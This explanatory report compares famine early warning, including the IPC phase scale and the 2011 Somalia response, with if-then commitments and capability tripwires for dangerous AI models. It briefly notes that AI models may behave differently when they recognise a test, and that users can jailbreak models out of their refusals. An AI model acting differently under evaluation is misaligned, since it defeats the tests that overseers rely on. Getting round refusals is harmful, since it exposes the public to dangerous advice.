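# Triggers for action in a rapid AI transition: lessons from famine early warning

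## Indicators, thresholds and commitments to act

Famine early warning tracks rainfall, harvests, food prices, child malnutrition and deaths so that governments and aid agencies can anticipate hunger in time to save lives. Many of the specialist early warning units in Africa date from the 1980s, and analysts worldwide now grade acute hunger on a common five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). In the past few years, AI companies and some governments have begun to set up a comparable system of tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, with promises about what a developer will do if a model has them.

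A warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time. The UN's disaster office defines an early warning system as one that includes monitoring and forecasting and enables people, governments and businesses to take timely action (definition reproduced in CSIS's *AI and Global Food Security*). Bailey (2013) concluded in *Managing Famine Risk*, a Chatham House study, that famine early warning systems have a good record of predicting food crises but a poor record of prompting an early response.

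The failure occurs despite long notice. Warnings come seconds before an earthquake, minutes before a tornado, days before a hurricane and months before a famine. In the United States, a radar-based system introduced in 1989 lengthened the average tornado warning from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes and raised the share of tornadoes with any warning from 35 to 60 per cent. Bailey credits these gains with a 45 per cent fall in the rate of tornado deaths over the 1990s. Four extra minutes helped so much because a household under a tornado warning only has to decide whether to shelter, and sheltering unnecessarily does little harm. A famine warning goes to dozens of governments and agencies that must agree on a plan. Each can hope that another will pay, and those with the most money are only weakly accountable to the people at risk. Longer notice also gives them more room to delay, which Bailey calls the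 early warning paradox.

A *rapid AI transition* is a period in which AI abilities grow so fast that institutions have months or less to respond to each change. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and that progress might accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. At this pace, if a government needed a year to settle its response to a model, the developer would already have replaced that model.

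A rapid AI transition could give as little notice as a tornado and involve as many decision-makers as a famine. The natural remedy is to decide how to respond before a warning arrives, which requires some precision about what counts as a warning.

### The vocabulary of warning

An *indicator* is a quantity people measure to judge how a situation stands or where it is heading. The amount of grain a herder can buy with one goat is an indicator of hunger. A model's score on a set of virology questions is an indicator of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

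A *leading indicator* moves before the harm, and a *lagging indicator* moves with it or after it. Failed rains precede a hunger crisis by months, while the death rate climbs only once the crisis is killing people. For AI, a model's success at separate steps of a cyberattack in a laboratory would be a leading indicator, and a count of real attacks by a model would be a lagging one. Bailey observes that donors respond more readily to outcomes such as mortality than to risk factors such as rainfall or food prices, so the most persuasive evidence tends to come last. He proposes forecasting death and malnutrition rates so that donors can see the risk in the terms they care about. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports that some researchers would rather reset the benchmarks around earlier signs of stress, such as falling birth weights.

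A *threshold* is the level of an indicator at which a classification changes. One of the three conditions for famine is that 30 per cent of children in an area are too thin for their height (UN News, 2024). A threshold for an AI model might be a one-in-ten chance that a novice could build a weapon of mass destruction with the model's advice. People choose where to set thresholds. World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?* describes an alternative scale on which famine conditions begin at one death per 10,000 people per day and 10 per cent of the population acutely malnourished. On that scale, most of the places that the IPC puts one phase below famine would be classified as in famine.

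A *trigger* is a threshold with a specific action attached to it in advance; the glossary entry in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Trigger mechanism* also requires the criterion to be fixed beforehand. An aid agency might agree to release cash to farmers once the forecast for seasonal rain drops below a set level, or an AI company might agree to withhold a model from the public once the model passes a particular test. According to Bailey, triggers are attractive because settling both the threshold and the action in advance shields the decision from politics and from officials' caution. But he warns that a trigger can guarantee a response without guaranteeing the right one, because the best response to a given crisis depends on an assessment that nobody can complete in advance. He therefore expects workable triggers to be modest, such as releasing a small sum for a rapid analysis that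 leads to a plan with further decision points.

Warning systems go wrong in two ways. A *missed alarm* is a danger that arrives without a timely warning. According to a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa, the IPC acknowledges that its analysts did not warn early enough that South Sudan seemed headed for famine in 2020, because they had not factored in organised violence. Similarly, an AI model might fail a test for a dangerous ability, then display that ability in use after someone prompts it differently or connects it to better tools. A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that is absent or never comes. For example, an agency might ship food for a drought that good rains then end, or a model might score well on a test of weapons knowledge because the answers were in its training data.

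Reducing false alarms usually means missing more crises, and vice versa. Forecasters become more confident as data accumulate, but less time is left to act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Officials have more to fear from acting on a false alarm than from waiting too long. Bailey found that people in the aid system might expect to lose their jobs for spending money on a crisis that never happened, but nobody expects to be punished for waiting for certainty. Success is also hard to prove, because a crisis that early aid averted looks much like one that analysts exaggerated. AI developers probably face a similar imbalance. A company that holds back a model over a false alarm loses sales at once, while much of the damage from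 a missed alarm would fall on other people.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition comes true. The idea took shape for AI in 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It proposed that each developer say in advance which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, how it would test for the rest, and whether it was prepared to pause. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues introduced the name in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They wanted companies to make such commitments until regulation was complete, and governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones.

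Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the 2023 proposal, gave the fullest general account a year later in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In his formulation, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of those would want to use it for harm, but a widely available model with the same knowledge would give it to anyone. The condition, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His footnotes roughly specify a person with a college education but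 no deep relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. They put a "substantial" chance at more than about 10 per cent.

Once a model passes the tripwire, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Both requirements are necessary because secure storage does not prevent jailbreaks, the patterns of dialogue that users in 2024 could use to talk models out of their refusals, and anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

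It is hard to know when a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would tell novices to build and release a weapon, give half of them the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model in a chat window, to learn which steps beginners fail at and where advice helps most. Most testing in 2024 was much simpler and consisted of questions about biology and chemistry.

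Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through a real project, so a model that does badly on these question tests is unlikely to be a dangerous guide. A model that does well may or may not be one. Developers soon faced this uncertainty. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

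To allow for uncertain measurement, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the "then" part of a commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. He cites the first policy of the AI company Anthropic. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, and to set its alarm about sixfold below the level of concern. Because the buffer is larger than the interval between tests, a model should not cross all of it before the next test. This works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute.

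Karnofsky ties restraint to evidence partly so that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can support the same commitment. Those who expect them soon think it will soon restrict developers, while those who expect them in decades, or never, think it will require little more than some testing. Developers of harmless models avoid expensive precautions. The commitment also gives test designers a definite target and companies a reason to build protections before they need them.

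METR acknowledged that the compromise satisfies both camps only if the evaluations are accurate enough. Bengio and colleagues doubted that they were, arguing that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show its absence. They concluded that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins, and that developers of the most advanced systems should carry the burden of proof by making a structured case that their plans keep risk acceptable. When the evidence is ambiguous, a developer that has to prove safety must stop, whereas a plain tripwire rule would let it continue. Adding a safety margin to the tripwire reduces this difference but does not remove it.

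Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a model has a tripwire capability, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody is testing for. He also concedes that the approach suits a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many lesser incidents. He thinks that in the long run voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that partial enforcement could put careful companies at a disadvantage. He accepts that early commitments may therefore include escape clauses, which release a developer if a rival outside the scheme is close to building something more capable. METR's version would require a developer that used the clause to say openly that its work was no longer safe.

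His most serious concession for a rapid transition is that the commitments may not be ready if extremely dangerous abilities arrive within a few years. He describes the work as prototyping. He sketched a timetable in which voluntary policies would spread for a year or two, followed by formal standards and audits, with regulation possible after roughly two years. Those two years have passed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but in early 2026 most risk management was still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy, which had rested on if-then commitments.

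### Why famine is a useful comparison

AI triggers have almost no history, but famine warning has roots in the Famine Codes of nineteenth-century India. Donors began funding its modern form after the Sahel famine of the 1970s. *Famine early warning and information systems in conflict settings*, a paper from Tufts University, describes a large expansion of these systems over the past two decades and unprecedented sophistication. Because the warnings are graded and public, researchers can compare what analysts said at each stage with what governments did next.

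One success was in the Sahel in 2012, when donors and agencies responded fairly swiftly to warnings. Bailey thinks they did so mainly out of shame at having let famine develop in Somalia the year before. But Ferris notes in *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI* that 2025 was the first year with two famines at once since the IPC began in 2004.

Bailey's diagnosis is the main reason to expect the comparison with famine early warning to be useful. He found that the chief obstacles to early action were politics and incentives, and that officials used the remaining scientific uncertainty largely as an excuse for delay. If he is right, better tests of AI models will not by themselves produce faster decisions.

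The measurements used in famine early warning transfer poorly to AI. Hunger crises recur and tend to follow a known course, from failed rains through poor harvests and distress sales of livestock to migration and death, so aid agencies can set their triggers by studying past disasters, as Anticipation Hub describes. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind in Karnofsky's example, so there are no comparable cases for calibrating AI triggers. AI models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested, which droughts do not. The lessons from famine are therefore inferences about AI that no government or company has yet tested. They are better supported on how officials treat unwelcome warnings than on where to set thresholds.

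## How the famine scale works

A unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization started the IPC in Somalia in 2004. Agencies there needed a common way to describe how bad a hunger crisis was, since ambiguous warnings are easy to ignore. The unit published its first manual in 2006, and by 2012 a partnership of agencies had turned the Somali scheme into a global one. More than 30 countries now use it, according to an IPC fact sheet (2024), and West Africa and the Sahel have a closely related scale called the Cadre Harmonisé. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) reports that 266 million people were in acute food insecurity in 2025, or 22.9 per cent of the population analysed.

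### Five phases and the 20 per cent rule

Analysts estimate how many households are in each of five phases, then give the whole area a single phase. The table condenses the main reference table in the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021).

| Phase | Typical household | Children acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people a day | Purpose of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meets its food and other basic needs | Under 5% | Under 0.5 | Build resilience, reduce disaster risk |
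| 2 Stressed | Has just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 | Reduce disaster risk, protect livelihoods |
| 3 Crisis | Goes short of food, or avoids it only by using up essential assets | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 | Urgent: protect livelihoods, reduce food gaps |
| 4 Emergency | Has large food gaps, or avoids them only by desperate steps such as selling its land | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 | Urgent: save lives and livelihoods |
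| 5 Famine | Has an extreme lack of food and has run out of ways to cope | 30% or more | 2 or more | Urgent: prevent widespread death and the collapse of livelihoods |

Below Phase 5, analysts rely mainly on what households eat and what they do to obtain food. Malnutrition and death figures serve as supporting evidence, because an outbreak of disease can raise both without any shortage of food.

An area takes the worst phase that at least 20 per cent of its people have reached, counting those in worse phases. Suppose that the people of a district are spread like this:

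| Phase | Share of people | Share in this phase or a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |

The district is in Phase 3 because 40 per cent of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. Only 15 per cent are in Phase 4 or worse, which is too few to put the district in Phase 4.

A district's phase does not show how its people are spread across the phases. If 200,000 people live in this district, 10,000 of them have an extreme lack of food, even though the map shows the district two phases short of famine. If another 5 per cent of the population moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4, the district would move up a phase, although the number of people in need of urgent help would be the same. For this reason, analysts are supposed to publish the share of people in each phase along with the district's phase whenever their evidence is good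 enough.

The phase also describes conditions with aid included. A district where food deliveries keep most families fed may be classified as Phase 2, then deteriorate quickly if the deliveries stop. Maps use a symbol to mark areas where at least a quarter of households get at least a quarter of their calories from food aid, but the IPC manual has no method for estimating how many people would be in need without that aid.

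### How analysts settle on a phase

The IPC analyses existing data rather than collecting its own. In each country, a technical working group from government, UN agencies, charities and universities gathers the available surveys, price records and rainfall estimates. The government hosts the group where feasible. A round of analysis usually takes one to three months and centres on a workshop of about a week. Most groups complete two to four rounds a year.

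The indicators often conflict. Surveyors may ask how many kinds of food a household ate, how often it went to bed hungry and whether it has sold animals, and the answers can point to different phases. The manual gives cut-offs for the common indicators but no formula for combining them. Analysts have to weigh all the evidence in its local context, which the IPC calls convergence of evidence.

The manual illustrates this with a 2016 analysis of Tete, in Mozambique, where 44 per cent of households had a "poor" score for the range and frequency of the foods they ate. A poor score normally indicates Phase 4 or 5, so this measure alone would have put Tete in Phase 4. But the analysts noticed that 13 per cent of households scored poorly even in a normal year, because local people live largely on cereals and vegetables. Fewer than 10 per cent had resorted to emergency measures, and none of the wider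 evidence pointed to Phase 4, so the analysts classified Tete as Phase 3.

Each piece of evidence gets a reliability score, based on how sound the method was and how recent the data are. A survey counts as reliable if it covers at least 25 clusters of households and dates from the current season. A survey of five clusters and 90 households counts as somewhat reliable. A traveller's report of dry fields two months ago may help explain a finding but does not count towards the minimum evidence. The map shows the phase as a colour and the strength of the evidence as one to three stars, so a reader can tell a severe situation with thin evidence from a mild one with good evidence.

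The working group looks for consensus, which need not be unanimous. An organisation that still disagrees can have its minority view put to decision-makers. If the dispute is about Phase 4, the organisation can ask for an external review, in which officers who took no part in the analysis spend three to five days checking it remotely. The manual also encourages the group to show its results to senior officials before publishing them, to double-check the findings and build support for them. This also gives a government that dislikes the results time to object. If the official release is slow, the IPC aims to post preliminary results within 21 days.

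The US Agency for International Development set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, according to the Lieber Institute's *Food Security Assessments and International Law*. FEWS NET belongs to the IPC partnership and uses the same scale and manual, but its analyses do not necessarily rest on a consensus among agencies, so the IPC calls them "IPC-compatible". FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* gives timing, urgency and the need for independence as the reasons for working this way. FEWS NET maps current conditions and projects them over the next eight months. A second set of maps shows an exclamation mark wherever conditions would probably be at least one phase worse without aid, which partly fills the gap in the IPC's own method.

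### What counts as famine

For Phase 5 the 20 per cent rule is not enough. An area is in famine only if it meets three conditions at once:

- at least 20 per cent of households have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished, meaning that they weigh far too little for their height or have swelling caused by malnutrition;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

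The third condition means 20 deaths a day in an area of 100,000 people. Over the 90 days that a mortality survey ideally covers, that comes to 1,800 deaths, or nearly one person in 50. Analysts leave out deaths from injury, such as those caused by shelling. An area or group can qualify with as few as 10,000 people.

A household that meets the first condition is in "Catastrophe", the household version of Phase 5. Many households can be in Catastrophe without a famine, either because they are less than a fifth of the population or because malnutrition and deaths have not yet reached the famine thresholds. Deaths usually reach theirs last, so a classification of current famine is by definition a lagging indicator. According to the IPC manual, action at that point is "a late response because many will have died by then".

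Deaths are also the hardest of the three to measure, especially where fighting keeps survey teams out. The IPC therefore grades the evidence. *Famine with solid evidence* means there is clear and compelling evidence for all three conditions. *Famine with reasonable evidence* means there is clear evidence for two, and analysts reasonably judge from everything else they know that the area has probably met the third. Until 2022 the second grade was called "Famine Likely". Both grades describe the same severity, and the new name makes it clearer that the doubt is about the evidence.

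The manual, which predates the change of name, calls for immediate large-scale action under either grade. The only difference is that the weaker grade also comes with an urgent request for more data.

The standard of evidence is also lower when access is poor. For areas that aid workers can barely reach, analysts may rely on brief helicopter visits or interviews with people who have just left. Under the weaker grade, they may use arm measurements instead of weight and height, with a threshold of 15 per cent instead of 30, which later became contentious in Gaza. These allowances make it less likely that a famine goes unrecognised because nobody could survey it, but they also give critics more to dispute.

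Two kinds of statement about future famine are easy to confuse. A *famine projection* is a classification that analysts make when they think famine is the most likely outcome in a stated future period, even if the area is still below all the thresholds. A *risk of famine* statement describes a scenario that is worse than analysts expect but has a realistic chance of happening. It is not a classification, and the IPC does not allow analysts to accompany it with estimates of how many people would be affected.

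For South Sudan, the World Peace Foundation's (2025) list of past reviews shows a risk of famine in Unity State in February 2016 and a famine in two parts of the state a year later. It also shows a famine projection for Greater Baggari in December 2017 and a famine with reasonable evidence in December 2020 in Pibor, where violence and flooding had cut people off from aid. The risk statement for Unity was the earliest public sign of famine in that list, and it was also the weakest kind of statement the IPC makes.

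### The Famine Review Committee

Under the IPC's rules, the independent experts of the Famine Review Committee must check a famine classification before anyone publishes it. The rule covers both grades of evidence, projections as well as current famines, and classifications that organisations such as FEWS NET make on their own. The committee has four to six members with expertise in food security, nutrition and mortality. It dates from 2014, when it was called the Emergency Review Committee, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*.

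A review can start in any of four ways:

- the country's working group concludes that at least one area is in famine;
- the working group cannot agree on whether there is a famine;
- the IPC's central office, the Global Support Unit, is concerned about famine conditions;
- one of the IPC's global partners formally requests a review.

The central office or a single partner can start a review without the working group's agreement. This matters most when the government hosting the group is hostile, because that government may be able to delay or block agreement there.

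The Global Support Unit first assembles a team of specialists who had no part in the original analysis. They check whether the working group followed the rules and list the issues for the committee. The committee then examines all the evidence and decides whether a famine classification is plausible. It can confirm or reject the working group's finding. If the evidence falls short of the usual minimum, the committee can still support the weaker grade of famine, based on the evidence as a whole and on expert judgement.

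The Famine Review Committee sends its conclusions to the working group, the IPC's steering committee and the national government. The working group may adjust its final analysis in response, and the IPC publishes the review committee's report on its website beside the country report. FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* gives two to three weeks as the typical length of the whole process. In that time, an area of 100,000 people with a death rate exactly at the famine threshold would lose 280 to 420 people. This is quick for a scientific review, and the delay is probably worth accepting for a verdict that is harder to dismiss, but only if agencies send food without waiting for the result.

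### What a classification obliges anyone to do

The manual says that Phase 3 and above require urgent action, but its entry for each phase gives only the purpose of that action, not who must act, how much they must spend or by when. It describes decisions taken after a classification as "a separate and distinct process" and warns that the IPC does not guarantee that the necessary action will follow. In the previous section's terms, the IPC has thresholds but almost no triggers. The clearest exception is that a possible famine classification triggers a review.

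Classifying a famine is also separate from declaring one. The IPC says it does not declare famines. It supplies the analysis, and governments or international agencies then decide whether to make a formal statement. Better World Campaign's *Expert insights from Vincent Valdmanis* says instead that only sovereign states make official declarations, and that fear of blame usually stops them. News reports often blur the distinction between classifying and declaring, and so do specialists. FEWS NET's guide to the review process, for example, uses "declare" for what the IPC calls classifying.

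Neither act creates a legal duty by itself. The World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025) points out that "famine" is not a legal term, even though the UN has adopted the IPC's definition for its own use. The relevant legal duties come from the law of armed conflict. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that this law prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare, and that the prohibition binds every party to a conflict, including armed groups that have signed no treaty. An army that deliberately starves a town breaks this rule whether the town is in Phase 2 or Phase 5. A classification can still serve as evidence, and lawyers have submitted IPC estimates to the International Court of Justice.

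No phase releases funds automatically either, unless a donor has written that phase into its own rules. In practice, though, a famine finding has considerable force. Valdmanis credits IPC findings with releasing funding and speeding up the global response. An NPR report carried by WBHM, *What does it take for a famine to be declared in Gaza?*, describes the higher phases as powerful tools for mobilising a response, but says they mandate nothing. Governments and agencies use the scale to guide more than $6 billion of food aid a year. Even so, funding for hunger relief in 2023 fell short of the estimated need by 33 to 53 per cent.

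### Caution at the 20 per cent line

Funding tends to depend on the phases, so analysts might be tempted to exaggerate, and many donors believe they do. In 2021 the IPC asked researchers to evaluate its system, and they began with about 20 interviews at organisations that use it. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, users tended to assume that the IPC overstates crises. One donor thought working groups had an incentive to inflate the number of people in Phase 3 to attract funding. Nobody interviewed worried that the groups were too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

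*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson, Lentz and colleagues, *Nature Food*, 2025) examined nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 and found that they tended to undercount people facing acute hunger. The assessments covered 917 million people, many of them more than once.

The first test concerned the line between Phase 2 and Phase 3, which an area crosses when 20 per cent of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. Actual hunger should not cluster on either side of that line, so if analysts simply reported what they found, the number of assessments should change smoothly around 20 per cent. Inflating the figures to attract aid would produce an excess of assessments at 20 per cent or just above it, while understating them would produce an excess just below.

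The researchers grouped the assessments into steps of five percentage points and fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many would fall in each step without the threshold. They found 46 per cent more assessments than expected at the 15 per cent step and close to the expected number at 20 per cent. There were 15 per cent fewer than expected at 25 per cent and 19 per cent fewer at 30 per cent. The surplus below the threshold was about as large as the shortfall above it, as one would expect if working groups had moved borderline areas down from Phase 3 to Phase 2.

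To estimate how many people the IPC misses, the researchers compared the working groups' figures with the survey indicators those groups had used, for 1,849 of the assessments, from 15 countries. A plain average of the indicators for each area implied that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, 66.2 million more than the working groups' total of 226.9 million. That difference is the source of the headline finding that the IPC misses about one hungry person in five. Using the most alarming indicator in each area instead would raise the total to 488.2 million, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

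The nudging at the 20 per cent line accounts for only about 4.3 million of the 66.2 million people in this gap, by the researchers' rough calculation. Most of the gap comes from areas well away from the line, where working groups chose lower figures than the average of their own indicators.

The reliability of the one-in-five figure is debatable. Nobody can observe the true number of hungry people, and a plain average treats every indicator as equally informative, which the IPC's analysts are trained not to do. In Tete, the analysts had good reasons for discounting the most alarming score, but this method would tend to count their judgement as an error. To check whether one bad indicator was producing the gap, the researchers left each out in turn, and the gap remained. They also tested whether working groups had lowered their figures because they expected aid, but only Afghanistan had enough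 data, and the effect there was slight and statistically weak. The gap seems too consistent for local knowledge to explain all of it, since undercounting outweighed overcounting in 14 of the 15 countries.

The bunching result is more convincing because it does not require knowing how many people were really hungry. It does depend on the shape of the fitted curve, and it cannot show anyone's motives. The researchers favor the explanation that working groups know people suspect them of exaggerating, so they give cautious estimates when the data are unclear. In support, they found that the groups' estimates fell further below the average when the indicators disagreed more. They found no undercounting in Phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer. Their sample contained only one Phase 5 classification, so it provides little evidence on whether analysts are also too cautious about famine.

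If the explanation is right, the fear of false alarms that Bailey found among aid officials also affects the people who produce the warnings. Those who test AI models could face similar pressure when a result just over a threshold would delay a release. This is only an inference, and it would be hard to check the same way. The famine researchers needed thousands of assessments on a common scale to see the pattern, while AI developers have tested far fewer frontier models and set their thresholds differently.

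## Somalia 2010-2011: eleven months of warnings and a late response

The 2011 famine in southern Somalia is a good test of what early warning can achieve, because hardly anyone faults the warnings. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) describes them as sufficient, timely and robust. Donors and aid agencies still did little on a large scale until the UN declared a famine.

Somalia had been without an effective central government since 1991. By 2010 the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab ran much of the south and was at war with a transitional government that Western donors and the UN supported. The United States listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation. FEWS NET and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), the UN unit that had created the IPC, monitored hunger in the area.

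### From the first warning to the declaration

Good rains between April and June 2010 reduced hunger in most of rural Somalia. In August, both services warned that the gains might not last, because La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that tends to bring drought to East Africa, threatened the next rainy season. On 2 November FEWS NET advised that helping herders and farmers in advance could soften the effects. The October to December rains then failed, and so did the harvest that depended on them. By early 2011, 2.4 million Somalis were acutely short of food, according to *2011 famine in South Somalia*, a chronology by Nur, Busili and other FSNAU nutrition analysts.

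The explicit famine warning came on 15 March, in FEWS NET's *East Africa Food Security Alert* (2011). The alert expected the coming rains to be 60 to 80 per cent of normal, which would make a severe crisis worse. If they were less than half of normal, "localized famine conditions" were possible in farming areas of Juba and Hiran, in the south, where more than a quarter of children were already acutely malnourished. The alert called existing aid inadequate and called for large-scale planning to begin immediately.

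Later accounts make this warning sound firmer than it was. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* calls it a specific famine warning, and according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*, the analysts thought famine likely if the rains failed. In March they had written only that famine was "possible" in the worst case. In the IPC's terms, this was closer to a risk of famine than to a famine projection. The areas where the UN later declared famine were all outside Juba and Hiran, although FSNAU found famine-level food shortages in parts of Juba. A donor reading the alert would have known that southern Somalia was in grave danger, but not whether famine was coming or exactly where.

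The doubt shrank quickly after 6 May, when FEWS NET reported that the April rains had been poor. In June food prices reached a record. FSNAU ran 18 surveys in the south in July, managing most of them remotely. In Bay region 58 per cent of children were acutely malnourished. Among farmers along the river in Lower Shabelle, about six people in every 10,000 were dying each day, three times the famine threshold. On 20 July the UN declared famine in Lower Shabelle and part of Bakool. It added four more areas by early September and declared the famine over on 3 February 2012, after better rains and a large relief effort.

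The two services produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors between August 2010 and the declaration (Bailey 2012, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*). Over the same months, the agencies' joint appeal for funds for Somalia stayed flat, and so did donors' contributions. Donors had provided $309 million by 20 July and $625 million by 20 August, so more money arrived in that one month than in the previous seven. The agencies also raised their appeal from $530 million to more than $1 billion (ENN, *Dangerous delay in responding to Horn of Africa early warnings of drought*).

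Treatment expanded more slowly than funding. Nur and colleagues report that feeding programmes reached 7,500 severely malnourished children a month in early 2011 and 9,000 in August, when about 190,000 Somali children were severely malnourished. The United States pledged $28 million on 28 July, but Global Issues' *Famine Relief in Somalia Stymied by Access* (2011) reported that none of it was likely to reach the two regions where famine was first declared.

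### How many people died

The standard estimate is 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about 133,000 of them among children under five. It comes from *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013), a study that FSNAU and FEWS NET commissioned. These deaths amounted to 4.6 per cent of the population of southern and central Somalia and about one in ten of its children under five.

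Somalia does not register deaths systematically, so the researchers had to estimate them. For each month and each of 42 groups, such as the herders or the displaced people of one region, they calculated excess deaths by subtracting the death rate expected without the emergency from the actual rate and multiplying the difference by the group's population.

When a household survey covered a group in a given month, they used the survey's death rate. Otherwise, they predicted the rate with a statistical model fitted to 205 surveys from 2007 onwards. The model's inputs included armed clashes, epidemics, the availability of aid and the amount of grain a day's wage could buy. To estimate how many people would have died without the emergency, they ran the model again as if wages had kept their purchasing power and malnutrition had not set off epidemics.

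The published margin of error, 244,000 to 273,000, understates the uncertainty because it leaves out uncertainty about this baseline. Two other baselines, in which the researchers had less confidence, gave estimates as low as 143,000. The total also combines the effects of drought, prices, conflict and reduced aid, so it doesn't measure how many people a faster response would have saved.

The timing of the deaths is more informative about the effects of delay. Excess deaths began to accumulate in October 2010 and exceeded 20,000 in every month from May to October 2011. These figures imply more than 40,000 excess deaths in May and June, before the UN declared a famine.

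### Why officials waited

Researchers had described the same failure two decades earlier. Buchanan-Smith, Davies and Petty (1994), in *Food Security*, traced what happened to famine warnings in 1990 and 1991 in Ethiopia, Sudan, Chad, Mali and the Turkana district of Kenya. They found that information was peripheral to most decisions about relief. Donors tended to act once malnutrition or deaths had risen, and officials who preferred not to act could use a demand for more precise data as an "escape-hatch". In Chad, food aid arrived twelve months after analysts had recommended it, during a bumper harvest.

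Buchanan-Smith and Davies published the full research in a 1995 book, *Famine early warning and response*. They traced the neglect of warnings to four sources: the information itself, politics, logistics, and the institutions that connect analysts to decision-makers. Donors responded mostly by paying for better information. By 2011 they had far better forecasts, and Bailey tried to explain why these had made so little difference. He drew on a two-day workshop and interviews with 30 people from donors, agencies and warning services.

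His explanation starts with donor officials' fear of false alarms. The official who released wasted money is easy to identify, but all the donors that waited share the blame for a late response, since none of them could have prevented the famine alone.

This caution is expensive even in purely financial terms. Bailey cites estimates from a study for Britain's aid department that early action in Wajir, a dry district of Kenya, would cost $85 million per drought, against $257 million for an emergency response. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, the expected cost of waiting is $257 million multiplied by the probability of a crisis, so acting early is cheaper whenever that probability is above about one in three. For southern Ethiopia the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million, which lowers the break-even probability to about 13 per cent, so a donor could save money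 by acting early even if most warnings proved false.

Somalia's long history of hunger made it harder to tell a disastrous year from a bad one. Malnutrition in many areas was always above emergency levels, and one aid worker told Bailey that the country's map "is painted red every year". Donors wanted forecasts of deaths, which the early warning services did not provide. One donor official called FEWS NET's February warning of a possible severe crisis "not useful to unlock resources".

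It was often unclear who in the agencies was supposed to decide whether to act. Staff in the region read the warnings, but headquarters controlled the response, often without naming a decision-maker or recording what was decided and by whom. Staff could feel they had done their duty once they had forwarded a warning by email. They were also responsible for existing programmes and balanced budgets, both of which an emergency response would disrupt.

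Even formally assigning responsibility did not help. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, led the group coordinating food aid in Somalia and was its "provider of last resort", which obliged it to do its utmost to ensure an adequate response. But WFP had left the south in January 2010, and nobody reassigned the role. Bailey's 2013 study reports that the group did not meet in the last five months of 2010. It met twice in early 2011 and then not again until just before the famine declaration. Agencies spent much of this time arguing over whether to hand out food or cash. WFP's country offices earned a margin on the food they delivered, which gave them a reason to prefer food.

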